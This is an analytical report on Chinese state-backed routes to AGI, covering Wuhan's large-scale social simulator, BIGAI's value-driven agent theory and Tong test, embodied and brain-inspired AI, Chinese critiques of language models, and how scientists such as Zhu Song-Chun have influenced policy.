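The best-documented case is in Wuhan, an industrial city of more than 13 million people in central China. In May 2021 the Institute of Automation, the technology company Huawei and the city's East Lake High-tech Development Zone (Optics Valley) announced a Wuhan General Artificial Intelligence Platform. They promised "autonomously controllable AGI", in Hannas and colleagues' translation. The phrase *zizhu kekong* (自主可控) is standard official language for technology that does not depend on foreign suppliers, and has little to do with keeping a powerful AI under control. The immediate aim was to spread AI through local industry, science and commerce.

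An AI computing centre that hosts Zidong Taichu opened in the zone the same month. In December 2021 the Institute of Automation added a local institute, Wuhan AI Research, with a planned team of 200.

According to Hannas and colleagues, the Wuhan centre started with 100 petaflops of computing power and reached 400 in September 2024. Chinese AI centres usually quote their speed for calculations with 16-bit numbers. At that precision, a single Nvidia H100, an American chip from 2022, runs at about 1 petaflop. If Wuhan follows that convention, its centre has the power of about 400 H100s, while a frontier model needs tens of thousands.

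A separate China Mobile centre in the city has a claimed capacity of 1,500 petaflops. Local media expected the citywide total to reach 30 exaflops in 2025, spread over many owners and uses. Hannas and colleagues call this the highest concentration in any Chinese city, but Chongqing reports the same amount for that year.

One result comes from a source outside Wuhan. The city's supercomputing centre, next door to the AI centre, came first and second on two tests in the November 2024 edition of Graph 500, an international ranking. The tests measure how fast a computer can search a huge network of points, not how well it can train a large model.

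The client numbers come from local officials and newspapers. The AI computing centre had 270 users in March 2023. By September 2024 it reportedly served 300 companies and had helped develop more than 200 applications. If the two counts are comparable, growth was slow over 18 months in which global demand for AI compute rose sharply. The whole city had 995 "AI enterprises" in 2023, but Hannas and colleagues explain that these firms use AI services rather than develop AI. The numbers are decent evidence that AI use is spreading, but very weak evidence about progress towards AGI.

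Peking University's institute arrived in the same zone in November 2022. Its executive director, Wu Zhiqiang, had been a professor of electrical engineering at Wright State University in Ohio. The institute's mission was to build a "large-scale social simulator" with Wuhan as the test bed. Hannas and colleagues think the rise of BIGAI "almost certainly" turned the original industrial project into a plan to govern the whole city with AGI.

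I don't think their evidence supports the claim that the two projects have merged. They point to a joint theme at a forum in October 2024, but the Institute of Automation's side has continued its own separate work. In November 2025 Wuhan AI Research opened a studio to simulate rivers, rainfall and water supplies, according to Wuhan University's *WHU and Wuhan AI Research launch AI-enhanced watershed simulator studio* (2025). This work has no obvious connection to governing people.

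### What the simulator does

The developers released version 1.0 of the simulator in October 2024. *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破* (2025), from the Peking University Wuhan Institute for Artificial Intelligence, gives the fullest account by reproducing a feature from the journal *Science*. The feature is not a peer-reviewed study, and it quotes only Zhu and a sociologist who works with him.

The simulator uses data on the 1.18 million people who live in Optics Valley, an area of about 518 square kilometres. The developers say the data are "de-identified", meaning they have removed names and other identifying details. The feature does not explain how they removed these details. At the 2024 launch, Zhu said the data came from individuals, groups and public services, but he did not list the databases.

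The developers use these data to build a three-dimensional copy of the district and fill it with AI agents. The agents represent residents, organisations such as companies and schools, and government bodies. Each has its own way of perceiving its surroundings and making decisions, and its own set of values, which come from Zhu's theory of intelligence. The agents interact through transport, trade and public services. In principle, a researcher can change one policy, run the simulation again and compare the two outcomes, which nobody can do with a real city.

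Officials are meant to get advance warning and advice. The developers mention urban planning, emergency response and the long-term effects of policies, and Zhu has added monitoring population flows. State media's launch report also mentioned public safety and preventing school bullying. Peking University's *Artificial General Intelligence Centers* describes a related project to simulate the history of whole civilisations to aid policymaking.

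De-identified records could be enough to predict crowding at a railway station, but a warning about a particular bully or victim would need data about identifiable children. Either the bullying application is limited to general patterns, or the simulator would need to be connected to a source of such data.

Hannas and colleagues suspect that the simulator is connected to China's "city brains", systems that collect live data from cameras and sensors to manage a city. They find the link "hard to ignore". Zhu denies that the simulator is a city brain. Optics Valley has its own city brain, which draws on surveillance video from across the district, according to China Daily's *OVC launches urban operation management platform* (2024). It was launched about a month before the simulator. The suspicion is reasonable because the same officials could presumably use both systems, but no published source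 shows data passing between them.

### Documented facts and developers' claims

The institute, its leaders, the release of a first version and official interest are all well documented. A new body called the National Intelligent Social Governance Experimental Comprehensive Base backed the launch forum. Hannas and colleagues also treat the science foundation's 2025 guide as confirmation of state backing, because one of its topics is realistic simulation with many agents. The guide is weaker evidence, since the passage they quote mentions neither the simulator nor Wuhan.

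The simulator's developers claim that it "accurately deduces" how a society will develop, but they report no figure for its accuracy. They could test it by publishing a forecast of how traffic or clinic visits will change after a new metro line opens, which outsiders could compare with the real numbers and with an ordinary statistical model's forecast. No such test appears to have been published as of October 2026, so the simulator is best regarded as a research prototype for now.

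Hannas and colleagues describe a cycle through which the simulator could lead to AGI, in which AI helps to run a city, learns from the results and becomes more intelligent. For that to work, officials would also have to act on the simulator's advice, and the developers would have to feed the results back into it. The published accounts do not describe any decision that officials made this way.

Tsinghua University has a similar system with a better scientific record. *AgentSociety* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to drive simulated people and studies, among other things, how inflammatory messages spread. It is better seen as a separate project from the Wuhan simulator, because Zhu presents his agents as fundamentally different from language models. Hannas and colleagues, however, regard it as a further development of that simulator. A journal accepted a version of the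 paper in July 2026. *Large-Scale Social Simulators*, an article on how to build and validate such systems, uses AgentSociety as its main example, but neither publication evaluates the Wuhan simulator.

### The project since 2025

Hannas and colleagues predicted in May 2025 that Beijing would extend the Wuhan system to the rest of the country if it seemed promising. Four months later, its developers still described it as limited to one city. They planned to open it to foreign researchers and, eventually, to simulate whole civilisations. The top level of the scheme in BIGAI's 2026 brochure has 100 million to 10 billion agents, at least 80 times the population of Optics Valley.

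The Chongqing plan of July 2026 is the best sign so far that the idea is spreading. The city lists a large social simulator among its institute's core technologies. It also wants a "social governance" platform that forecasts population trends and advises officials responsible for housing, public safety and health. This partly supports the prediction, but it is one city's decision, not a national roll-out. Chongqing has set no date for the simulator and no measure of whether it works.

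## What technical routes to AGI do Chinese state institutes pursue?

Huang Tiejun, who founded BAAI, sees three paths to AGI, as Hannas, Chang and colleagues report in *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (2025). The first relies on huge amounts of data and compute, the second on learning through action in an environment, and the third on emulating the brain. State institutes are following all three. BIGAI also has its own theory, in which an agent with built-in values decides for itself what to do.

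### An agent that sets its own tasks

Some Chinese critics describe large language models as "big data, small task", because developers train them on trillions of words just to predict the next one. Zhu Song-Chun, BIGAI's founder, wants "small data, big task" instead. He compares a language model to a parrot, which can repeat many words, and AGI to a crow, which can work out how to reach its goals in the real world. The comparison comes from another *Science* feature, from March 2025, which BIGAI reproduced on its website. BIGAI and Peking University supported the feature, so it is not an independent assessment.

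The theory is set out in full by He, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Formulation of AGI in the (C, U, V) Framework*, with Zhu as a co-author. U is the agent's set of skills, such as recognising objects or moving an arm. V is its set of values, such as health, comfort and responsibility. C is the cognitive architecture, the part that decides which skills and values to use. Their running example is a hungry agent in a kitchen:

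1. The agent selects a value. Its profile, a set of numbers that represents its character, gives some values more weight than others. Here food comes first, although a very diligent agent might finish its work before eating.
2. It selects skills that could serve this value, such as recognising food, reading a recipe and opening the fridge.
3. It uses these skills to draw a "parse graph" of the scene. The points of the graph are objects or people and the links are relations between them, for example that the stove heats the pot.
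4. It generates future graphs in which the value would be higher, such as one with a cooked meal.
5. It looks for a path from the present graph to a future one. This path is its task.
6. It acts, observes the result and adjusts its skills and its way of choosing.

For the actions themselves, the theory uses standard reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The agent looks for the best policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation:

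$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here *r* is the reward for taking action *a* in situation *s* at time *t*, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The formula is standard, but this agent is supposed to derive its task and reward from its values, where normally an engineer would choose them.

The link between a scene and a value is the hardest part of the design. In the framework of He and colleagues, this link is an unknown function that the agent has to learn from experience. They describe what the agent must learn more fully than how it could learn it.

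They also suggest training the network that draws the parse graphs on "large-scale labeled datasets", which doesn't fit well with "small data". Even if the agent needs only a few examples after this basic training, that would not distinguish Zhu's approach from large language models, which can also pick up a new task from a few examples in a prompt. The most relevant result that Hannas and colleagues list is a 2024 paper in *Science Advances*, co-authored by Zhu, on learning concepts from a few examples at human level, which is only one of the abilities that such an agent would need.

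The values form a hierarchy. An agent begins with its own safety and comfort, then learns to care about other individuals, and finally about the group. The examples of group values are democracy, civilisation and the rule of law, all on the Party's official list of "core socialist values". Hannas and colleagues argue that AI with built-in values would appeal to Chinese leaders because it could reinforce state ideology. The overlap fits their argument, but the framework would work equally well with other values, and the agent's profile can represent different cultures.

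Zhu calls Tong Tong, a simulated child who looks three or four years old, the first AGI agent. She is not AGI in the human-level sense, but the theory defines AGI as a process of learning rather than a level of ability, so a simulated toddler could count if she learned in the right way.

### How BIGAI tests its agents

BIGAI calls its test for such agents the Tong test, after *tong*, the first character of the Chinese word for "general". *The Tong Test* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2024) defines a task as a pair, $T = (\phi_{\text{initial}}, \phi_{\text{target}})$, where each $\phi$ is a set of similar states of the world. For example, a cup might be empty in all the initial states and full in all the target states. A computer can generate new tasks without limit by combining different objects, people and actions.

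The test covers five abilities (vision, language, reasoning, movement and learning), each with five levels. A separate five-level scale for values runs from survival needs to the good of the group. The agent receives six scores, each showing the highest level it reaches on one scale.

The testers observe an agent's values by putting it in a scene without instructions. If it moves a cup away from the edge of a table, for instance, they take this as a sign that it values safety. This is a good way to test initiative, which most AI tests don't measure because they start with an instruction. It is a weaker test of values, since a program that had only learned to tidy tables might also move the cup.

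Peng and colleagues also argue that AGI must be able to do infinitely many tasks, because if N tasks are not enough to make a system general, N + 1 are not enough either. The same reasoning would prove that no number of grains of sand makes a heap. They accept that, in practice, testers can use only a finite sample of tasks.

Another problem is that the platform fills gaps in an agent's abilities with its own built-in models. This lets a language model take the test even if it cannot move, but its score would partly measure BIGAI's software.

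A national research programme funded this work, but the paper only proposes a test and doesn't report a score for any agent. In Mindplex's *The Tong test for AGI*, Ben Goertzel considers such tests useful for work in progress. He doubts that anyone can measure general intelligence as precisely as temperature, because its definition is too loose.

BIGAI has since published scores on five tests in a simulator where AI programs control simulated people or robots. *TongSIM* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports these scores and describes the simulator's 115 indoor scenes and its virtual city with homes, schools, shops and traffic.

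| Test | What the agent has to do | Best automated result | Human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-up | Find and clear paper balls in several furnished rooms | Success in 60% of runs | 100% |
| Flood search | Work with four other agents to collect supplies and avoid hazards | 19.24 points per agent (random movement: −6.51) | None reported |
| Crowd crossing | Steer a four-legged robot past 30 moving pedestrians | 43.1 out of 100 | 92.7, by remote control |
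| Household tasks | Do eight kinds of task, such as jigsaws and laying a table | 24.53 out of 100 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | None reported |
| Seating plan | Ask guests what they want, explore the room and seat everyone | 47.8 on average (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | None reported |

None of these results is for Tong Tong. The agents in the clean-up and flood tests learned through standard reinforcement learning algorithms, the robot used standard path-planning software, and the last two tests evaluated other organisations' models. So the scores can't show whether a value-driven agent does better than a language model. BIGAI could find out by giving Tong Tong the same eight household tasks.

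Sun and colleagues gave the household test to 17 language models, including GPT-5. The models received pictures and a written list of each object's name, colour and position, and replied with commands such as "pick up". GPT-5 scored 69 for choosing gifts but less than 7 for jigsaws, building blocks and working out what buttons do. Poor object recognition can't fully explain the low scores, because the list already identified the objects.

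However, nobody reported how well a person would do with the same written commands, so the commands themselves may account for some of the shortfall. The testers also used only prompts to adapt the models, all of which date from 2025 or earlier.

### Embodied AI

Most Chinese work on embodied AI takes place outside BIGAI, in robotics centres and universities. The basic idea is that a robot repeatedly perceives its surroundings, predicts what an action would change, acts, and learns from the difference between its prediction and the result. If it predicts that a cup will slide when pushed, but the cup falls over, the mismatch shows an error in the robot's model of the world without a person labelling anything.

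*China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) lists the theoretical advantages of embodied AI. Robots should be less likely to "hallucinate", or make things up, because interacting with the physical world corrects their errors. They can also learn social skills from people, share what they learn across a network, and collect as much data as the size and variety of their surroundings allow.

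The first advantage is plausible for cups and doors, which a robot can push to test a belief, but not for law or history. The supply of data is unlimited only in principle, because somebody has to run a robot to record each movement, whereas text for language models was already on the internet. Shanghai's humanoid robot centre aimed to collect 10 million entries of physical data by the end of 2025, though an entry is not comparable to a word of text.

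Tan Tieniu, a senior scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, calls embodied intelligence "the only way" for AI to keep developing. Wang Yequan of BAAI and a co-author in Singapore write that researchers widely see it as essential to AGI or even as part of the definition. That overstates the agreement among researchers, since many definitions of AGI leave out physical skills.

Others treat the body as an addition to a language model. The computer scientist Yao Qizhi, who won the Turing Award, says "embodied AGI is the next step of large language models". The neuroscientist Pu Muming thinks a language model can serve as a robot's brain. In its 2023 guidance on humanoid robots, the industry ministry also asked for a "brain" that uses large models. State support for embodied AI is therefore poor evidence that officials have turned away from large models.

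In October 2024, China's National Library of Standards issued a guide to grading embodied intelligence in which the top grade, G5, is AGI. This gives the field an official final goal, but G5 will be a useful milestone only if it comes with tests that a robot could clearly fail.

Hannas and colleagues call embodied AI "a path to AGI" in their subtitle, but in their recommendations they accept that a body will not automatically lead to AGI and that much of this research may just produce more useful robots. They also say it is hard to know how well China is transferring skills from simulations to real robots. BIGAI has the same problem, since Sun and colleagues describe both of their methods for closing the gap between simulation and reality as experimental.

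### Brain-inspired AI and large models

The Institute of Automation in Beijing is trying to imitate human intelligence in a different way. Zeng Yi, who heads a laboratory there, is building a platform for general AI on spiking neural networks. In an ordinary neural network, each unit passes on a number whenever the network runs. In a spiking network, a unit adds up the signals it receives and sends a brief pulse only when the total passes a threshold. Units that stay silent need little energy, and the timing of the pulses can carry information.

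Brain-inspired researchers also want to change how networks learn. The standard method, backpropagation, traces each error back through the whole network. Pu and Xu Bo, who directed the institute when Hannas and colleagues wrote, suggest improving or replacing it with rules from biology. One such rule strengthens the connection between two neurons if the first fires just before the second. Rules like this use only local information, so they might allow a system to keep learning without losing what it has already learned.

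In September 2025 a team under Xu and Li Guoqi presented SpikingBrain, a brain-inspired language model. Dou reports in *Chinese Researchers Create Brain-Inspired AI Model Rivaling ChatGPT* (2025) that they trained it on hundreds of chips from the Shanghai company MetaX. According to Sankaran's *China claims brain-like AI breakthrough ‘100 times faster than traditional models’* (2025), the researchers say that it uses less power than ordinary models and works without chips from Nvidia, the leading American supplier. The speed in this headline, even if accurate, is weak evidence of the model's intelligence. SpikingBrain also shows that the brain-inspired route can be a way to run language models more efficiently, rather than an alternative to them.

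The same institute develops Zidong Taichu, its large model for text, images and sound. Such models usually turn words, parts of images and pieces of sound into lists of numbers that one network can process together. The network can learn, for example, to link the word "dog" with a photograph of a dog and the sound of a bark. BAAI and Shanghai AI Laboratory also pursue the large-model route, with Wu Dao and the Intern models respectively.

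Huang describes large models as "static" because even those that learn from photographs and recordings do not act on anything, and wants to combine them with brain-inspired and embodied systems. The institutes also have a practical reason not to rely only on making models larger, since the Wuhan centre that hosts Zidong Taichu has far too little compute to train a frontier model.

### The Chinese critique of language models

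The scientists quoted in Hannas and colleagues' January 2025 collection of objections disagree about how serious the flaws are. Zhu says that making existing models larger cannot lead to AGI, and compares China's progress with them to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is the moon. Tang Jie, who founded the AI company Zhipu, believes that scaling "still has a long way to go", although he thinks human-level AI will also need a body.

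The objections about mathematics have held up least well. Zhu said that language models lacked mathematical and causal reasoning, and Zheng Qinghua, the president of Tongji University, called their logic weak. Hannas and colleagues added that the models had no core "reasoning engine".

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. When it was released in July 2025, the best AI score was about 5%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% by September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch had corrected the problems and reduced their number from 50 to 43, but these changes can't plausibly explain such a large rise. Astra is therefore strong at mathematical reasoning, though it may lack other abilities.

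Peng and colleagues argued in 2024 that language models could not cope with unexpected situations outside language. The unfamiliar puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 partly test this. Astra scored 62.7% under the standard set-up, which is strong evidence that such models can do more than repeat patterns from their training. The score is weaker evidence about social situations, such as finding a baby crying on the floor, because the games contain no people. Astra scored 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between moves, which supports critics who said that language models would need additional parts.

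Several objections remain strong. Zheng pointed to "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage, and neither the mathematics problems nor the games test whether newer models have overcome this problem. Zhang Yaqin, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, criticised language models for low efficiency and poor understanding of the physical world. High scores don't show that the models are efficient, and the household results support his criticism about the physical world, at least for models from 2025.

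Zhu's literal claim about size may still be true, because the developers behind this progress made their models larger but also trained them to reason through problems and gave them better software. But his broader view that language models are a dead end now looks much less likely to be right. Tang and Huang's view that scaling would keep working but would not be enough has held up better.

Zhu also objects that nobody can interpret language models, and says that researchers could better control an agent whose cognitive architecture they had designed explicitly. This is partly convincing, because a person could read a parse graph and see what the agent believed was in the room. However, He and colleagues propose using neural networks to draw these graphs, so it might still be unclear why the agent believed it.

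These doubts may be less common among Chinese scientists than they seem. Hannas and colleagues searched for papers on both AGI and language models, found 63 that were relevant and listed 24 that address flaws in the models. One of the 24, which Tang co-wrote, is about controlling the text that a language model produces. The list shows that influential scientists take the problems seriously, but it doesn't show how many want a different route, because researchers can work on a technology's flaws without giving up on it.

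### Two ideas of self-improvement

Embodied AI and the American laboratories' plans both involve AI that improves itself, but in different ways. OpenAI and Anthropic expect recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems write code, run experiments and help design the next model, which could then do the same work better. In BIGAI's theory, the agent improves through its own experience, as a child does. It gains skills and values and gets better at choosing between them, but it doesn't need to design a successor.

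The two processes would run at very different speeds. A program can test changes to its code as fast as its chips allow, and thousands of copies can test different changes at once, whereas a robot learning to pour water has to wait for the water to flow on each attempt. Simulation removes some of this delay, although a robot trained this way also learns the simulator's errors. Sun and colleagues ran up to 48 copies of a training environment on one workstation, and the rate of data collection rose almost in proportion to the number of copies until other parts of the system limited it.

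BIGAI's theory also allows for an agent's skills, values and architecture to eventually stop changing. Researchers there call the question of when this will happen the "stopping problem". Supporters of recursive self-improvement, by contrast, often expect progress to accelerate, because each system is better at building the next one.

Automated coding should be the much faster approach if AI is held back mainly by a shortage of good algorithms and engineers. But AI may instead lack knowledge that it can get only by handling objects and living among people, and a better programmer could not write that knowledge down.

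The two could also be combined, with AI programmes building better simulators and robots revealing where those simulators are wrong. The chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, quoted by Hannas and colleagues, expects models to improve themselves through real-world feedback until they surpass humans.

### Theory, chips or manufacturing?

Zhu's interest in this approach clearly comes from a theory of intelligence. He was already criticising statistical models in 2017, and he led research on more crow-like machines at the University of California, Los Angeles, where Chinese chip shortages were irrelevant. According to Hannas and colleagues, other scientists in Beijing proposed embodied agents as an alternative route to AGI as early as 2021. This was before the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, but after it had restricted supplies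 to Huawei.

CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* interprets the State Council's 2017 plan as supporting brain-inspired AI as a route to general AI. The plan predates the chip shortage, but the shortage may explain some of the later enthusiasm for this approach. The SpikingBrain team emphasised low power use and Chinese chips, both of which would appeal to a country short of Nvidia chips.

The chip explanation works less well for robots, because a robot controlled by a large model still depends on the chips used to train the model, and simulations need chips too.

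Manufacturing explains the scale of official support for robotics better than the pursuit of AGI does. Beijing's plan for 2025–2027 aims for 10,000 robots and an industry worth 100 billion yuan (about $14 billion). Ningbo, a port city in eastern China, had 50 robotics companies by 2024. Local officials would have good reason to support these companies even if they thought AGI was impossible.

Changes in access to chips would help distinguish these motives. If institutes move money from brain-inspired and embodied research to larger language models as soon as they can buy enough chips, the shortage was probably an important reason for their earlier choice. If they keep their present priorities, theory or manufacturing would be a better explanation.

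The tests that officials attach to their funding would help show whether they want AGI or a robotics industry. A funder who wants AGI should care whether a robot can learn a task its designers never expected, even if it is too slow and expensive to sell. Price, reliability and the number of robots at work matter more to a funder who wants an industry, and Beijing's headline targets are of this kind.

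## How have leading scientists influenced Chinese policy?

Scientists in China can influence policy in several ways. Some sit on advisory bodies, and a few lecture the country's leaders in private. Others run state institutes, where they can act on their ideas without first persuading the Politburo. Members of the Chinese Academy of Sciences send the government written advice, and prominent scientists make their case in state media.

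The 863 Program, which began long before the current interest in AGI, is a well-documented case of scientists successfully influencing Chinese policy. In March 1986, four senior scientists wrote to Deng Xiaoping, then China's top leader, to warn that the country was falling behind in high technology. Deng approved their suggestion within days, and the resulting programme funded research for three decades. The Chinese Academy of Sciences still mentions it in the preface to a 2026 collection of its members' advice. Historians can trace the scientists' influence from the letter to Deng's decision to the funding, but they have much less evidence for AGI.

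### Zhu Song-Chun's move to Beijing

Zhu Song-Chun, who founded BIGAI, has used most of these routes. He grew up in Hubei province and won a full fellowship for a doctorate at Harvard. In 2002 he joined the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), where he became a leading researcher in computer vision (Thao and Ngo, *‘I have to do it’*, 2025).

In 2004 Zhu also co-founded the Lotus Hill Institute in his home town in China to build large datasets for AI. He had closed it by 2010, convinced that data and machine learning alone would not produce real intelligence. In 2012 a neural network won a competition based on the ImageNet image collection, setting off a boom in the methods he had recently given up. His campaign for a separate Chinese route to AGI therefore began as a minority view in an international scientific debate.

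He moved back to China in August 2020. He told a Harvard classmate that he was getting resources he could never have in the United States. He also moved because an earlier grant from Huawei had drawn suspicion and made it harder for him to raise money, and because his daughter was going to skate for China at the 2022 Winter Olympics.

Beijing's city government agreed to fund BIGAI. Many of the foreign-trained scientists who joined Zhu there came from his UCLA team, according to Georgetown research cited by *The Washington Times* (2024). Anonymous sources close to Zhu told *The Guardian* that he had received several hundred million dollars for research in five years. Even a small part of that would be far more than the National Natural Science Foundation's 2026 grants for next-generation AI methods. Zhu may well have gained more from the city government's support than from anything he has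 said to the central government.

### The "Two Bombs, One Satellite" proposal

Zhu is a member of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC), a national advisory body that meets every March at the same time as the legislature. Together the meetings are known as the Two Sessions. Both bodies have limited legislative power, as Yu notes in *Two Sessions on AI*, and the CPPCC cannot pass laws. Its members submit thousands of proposals a year, which ministries must reply to but don't have to adopt.

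In March 2023 Zhu proposed that China give AGI the same priority it once gave "Two Bombs, One Satellite". According to a report translated in ChinaTalk's *AI Proposals at 'Two Sessions'*, he expected AGI to be the strategic high ground of international competition for the next 10 to 20 years, and compared its influence to that of an atomic bomb in information technology. He argued that the first country to build it would have a decisive advantage. He also warned that the gap with the United States could widen, since Microsoft had already invested more than $3 billion in OpenAI and planned to invest another $10 billion.

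He wanted the central government to plan research, industry and investment funds for AGI together, under domestic control. His proposal invoked the prestige of the nuclear programme, but the translated report doesn't include the budget, deadline or responsible body that a comparable programme would need.

Other delegates were also responding to ChatGPT, which was then about three months old, and most of them wanted something more ordinary:

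- Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the cybersecurity company 360, wanted large companies and research institutes to team up as Microsoft and OpenAI had, and to build national open-source models.
- Liu Qingfeng, the president of the speech-recognition company iFlytek, asked for public computing and data platforms on which companies and institutes could train large models, and for more support for domestic chips and software.
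- Kou Gang, a professor in Chengdu, complained that Chinese developers were imitating each other. He asked for a single national system to share out computing power, and for special ministry projects on large models.

No official reply to Zhu's proposal appears to be public. Ministries publish only some of their replies, so this doesn't show that officials ignored him. But the state has not visibly given AGI the rank he asked for, and AGI has no known equivalent of Zhou Enlai's special committee.

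The Politburo first mentioned general AI in April 2023, less than two months after Zhu's proposal. The timing suggests that Zhu may have influenced the Politburo, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the proposal and the Politburo's statement. The Politburo also asked for an "innovation ecosystem", which is closer to Zhou Hongyi's language than to Zhu's.

By March 2024 Zhu was describing AGI differently, as a typical example of "new quality productive forces", Xi's new slogan for growth based on advanced technology (CGTN, *Artificial general intelligence representative of new quality productive forces*, 2024). In Global Times, another state outlet, he said that BIGAI's simulated child would one day pour tea and keep people company. He still presented AGI as a rivalry, calling it a "key battlefield" in *What CPPCC members say* (Ma, Cheng and colleagues, 2024). But he was clearly adapting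 his case to the leadership's priorities, and the government launched its "AI+" initiative at that month's political meetings.

In the January 2025 interview that CSET translated, he criticised as wasteful the "Battle of the Hundred Models" of 2023, when Chinese companies rushed to release similar language models. He said that investors had crowded into one fashionable area, duplicated each other's work and produced little that was new. He also argued that Americans had promoted the idea that data, compute and chips were insurmountable barriers, and that this discouraged investment elsewhere and drew capital to the United States. He wanted China to develop its own theory of AI and stop reacting to foreign trends.

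DeepSeek released R1 eight days after the interview came out. Zhu was right that a Chinese team could get close to the frontier with fewer chips than its American rivals. But DeepSeek was one of the companies in the crowded market he had criticised, and it succeeded with a large language model, the technology he wanted China to stop copying. His complaint about duplication also served his own interests, because BIGAI would be a natural place for any money the state took away from language models.

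### American questions about his grants

Zhu's proposal had a more visible effect in Washington. In November 2023, Tatlow reported in *How the U.S. Funded China's AI Ambitions* that the American government had awarded at least $30 million in grants for research that Zhu led. Two months later, five Republican chairs of congressional committees and subcommittees asked UCLA, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Defense Department for documents.

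The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024) announced the inquiry. The chairs asked why the funding had continued after Zhu set up an institute near Wuhan, apparently Lotus Hill, and took a post at a Beijing university that supports military research. He had also joined the Thousand Talents Plan, a Party programme that recruits scientists from abroad. The chairs pointed to two 2021 grants from the Office of Naval Research, worth $1.2 million in total. The grants went to a project that Zhu had once led, so they don't show that he received American military money in Beijing.

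*Republicans Launch Research Security Probe into Former UCLA Scientist* (McKenzie, 2024) reports that the NSF had told *Newsweek* it learned of the risks in Zhu's foreign ties only towards the end of his funding. The Defense Department said the grants had involved many researchers, and it defended international collaboration. UCLA did not respond to *The Washington Times*, and neither the university nor Zhu appears to have answered the lawmakers publicly.

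The lawmakers cited Zhu's remarks as a reason to end federal support for Chinese AI development. They said he had compared the AI race to the race for the atomic bomb in "military importance". In ChinaTalk's translation, the comparison is about influence in information technology, although he lists the military first among the fields that AGI would disrupt. The lawmakers also treated his words as a guide to China's intentions, but his call for a national programme suggests he didn't think China had one yet.

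### Zheng Nanning's lecture to the Politburo

A Politburo study session gives a scientist much better access to top leaders than a CPPCC seat does. The lecture usually fills most of the two-hour session. Party officials choose the lecturer and work with them on the text, which may be rehearsed up to three times, according to ChinaTalk. One professor who lectured in 2013 needed more than three months to prepare.

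Zheng Nanning, a specialist in computer vision and a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, lectured the Politburo on AI in April 2025. He had also been a chief scientist in the 863 Program. Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) reports that he "put forth suggestions for work", but does not describe them. In his speech afterwards, Xi stressed self-reliance and practical uses.

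Qian calls Zheng's lecture to the Politburo the most direct example of AGI-minded scientists gaining influence with China's top leaders. Zheng has large ambitions for AI. He has long described giving machines self-awareness and emotions as one of the field's three great challenges, and in a July 2025 speech he outlined a system that would break a goal into tasks, act, and learn from the results. But he gave that speech three months after the study session, so it is weak evidence of what he told the Politburo.

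The choice of Zheng may reflect Xi's views more than Zheng's influence. ChinaTalk argues that officials pick lecturers who will present what Xi expects to hear. Since at least 2016, Zheng has called for pursuing basic research and practical applications together, much as Xi did at the session. Gao Wen, who lectured at the 2018 session, later co-wrote a paper on the security risks of AGI. Both lecturers have taken AGI seriously, but neither session's official summary mentions it.

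A study session can still affect policy. In 2021 the industry ministry quoted a 2019 session in its guidance on blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies. After the 2025 session, provincial leaders hurried to show that they shared Xi's priorities, according to Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI*. They were responding to Xi's speech, so any advice about AGI that Zheng gave in private would not have reached them this way.

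### Should AGI be a national goal?

Chinese scientists and executives disagree about how much attention AGI deserves. Most of the positions below come from Qian's survey of public statements.

| Person | Position | View |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu Song-Chun | Director of BIGAI | AGI should have the rank of the nuclear and satellite programmes |
| Andrew Yao (Yao Qizhi) | Turing Award winner, Tsinghua University | Large models will remain the foundation for later advances, including embodied AI |
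| Zhang Bo | Director of Tsinghua's Institute for AI | AI will get to AGI by interacting first with people, then with virtual worlds and finally with the physical world |
| Zhou Bowen | Director of Shanghai AI Laboratory | The path to AGI combines general and specialist abilities |
| Ya-Qin Zhang (Zhang Yaqin) | Former president of Baidu, now at Tsinghua | AI will move beyond robots to a biological stage |
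| Gong Ke | Head of an institute for AI development strategy | Bringing AI to everyone matters more to China than pursuing AGI |
| Ren Zhengfei | Founder of Huawei | China should use AI to solve practical development problems |

The statements by Yao, Zhang Bo, Zhou and Ya-Qin Zhang are mostly about how to reach AGI. They are poor evidence of support for Zhu's proposal, because a scientist can believe that AGI is possible, and work on it, without wanting the state to reorganise its budget around it.

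Tan Tieniu, then deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, took a position between Zhu's and Gong's in a lecture to the Standing Committee of the national legislature (Tan, 2018, *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*). He called human-level AI the "grand ultimate goal" of the field but said that general AI was only at its starting stage. He blamed unrealistic goals for several past slumps in AI and wanted realistic ones for each stage of research. A Manhattan-style programme runs the same risk, since a government that promises AGI by a certain year may cut funding for all AI research if the year passes without it.

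Gong and Ren have a strong economic case. China's workforce is shrinking, and factories and hospitals can benefit from existing AI now, whereas nobody can plan when a scientific breakthrough will happen. Ren is less convincing when he says that Americans, by contrast, pursue AGI to answer philosophical questions about human and superhuman existence, because OpenAI defines AGI by its ability to do economically valuable work.

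The disagreement depends largely on how long the first country to build AGI would keep its lead. If other countries could match the first AGI within months, as DeepSeek nearly matched the American frontier in 2025, China would lose little by focusing on applications. But if the first AGI quickly helped its owner build better ones, latecomers might never catch up, and Zhu's urgency would be much more justified.

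People who prioritise the practical use of AI also have access to the leadership. In February 2025 Ren was one of a handful of business leaders who spoke at a televised meeting with Xi. The adoption targets in the "AI+" Opinions, published six months later, are much closer to Ren's and Gong's priorities than to Zhu's. That doesn't prove that Ren or Gong influenced the targets, because a government worried about growth would have good reason to set them anyway.

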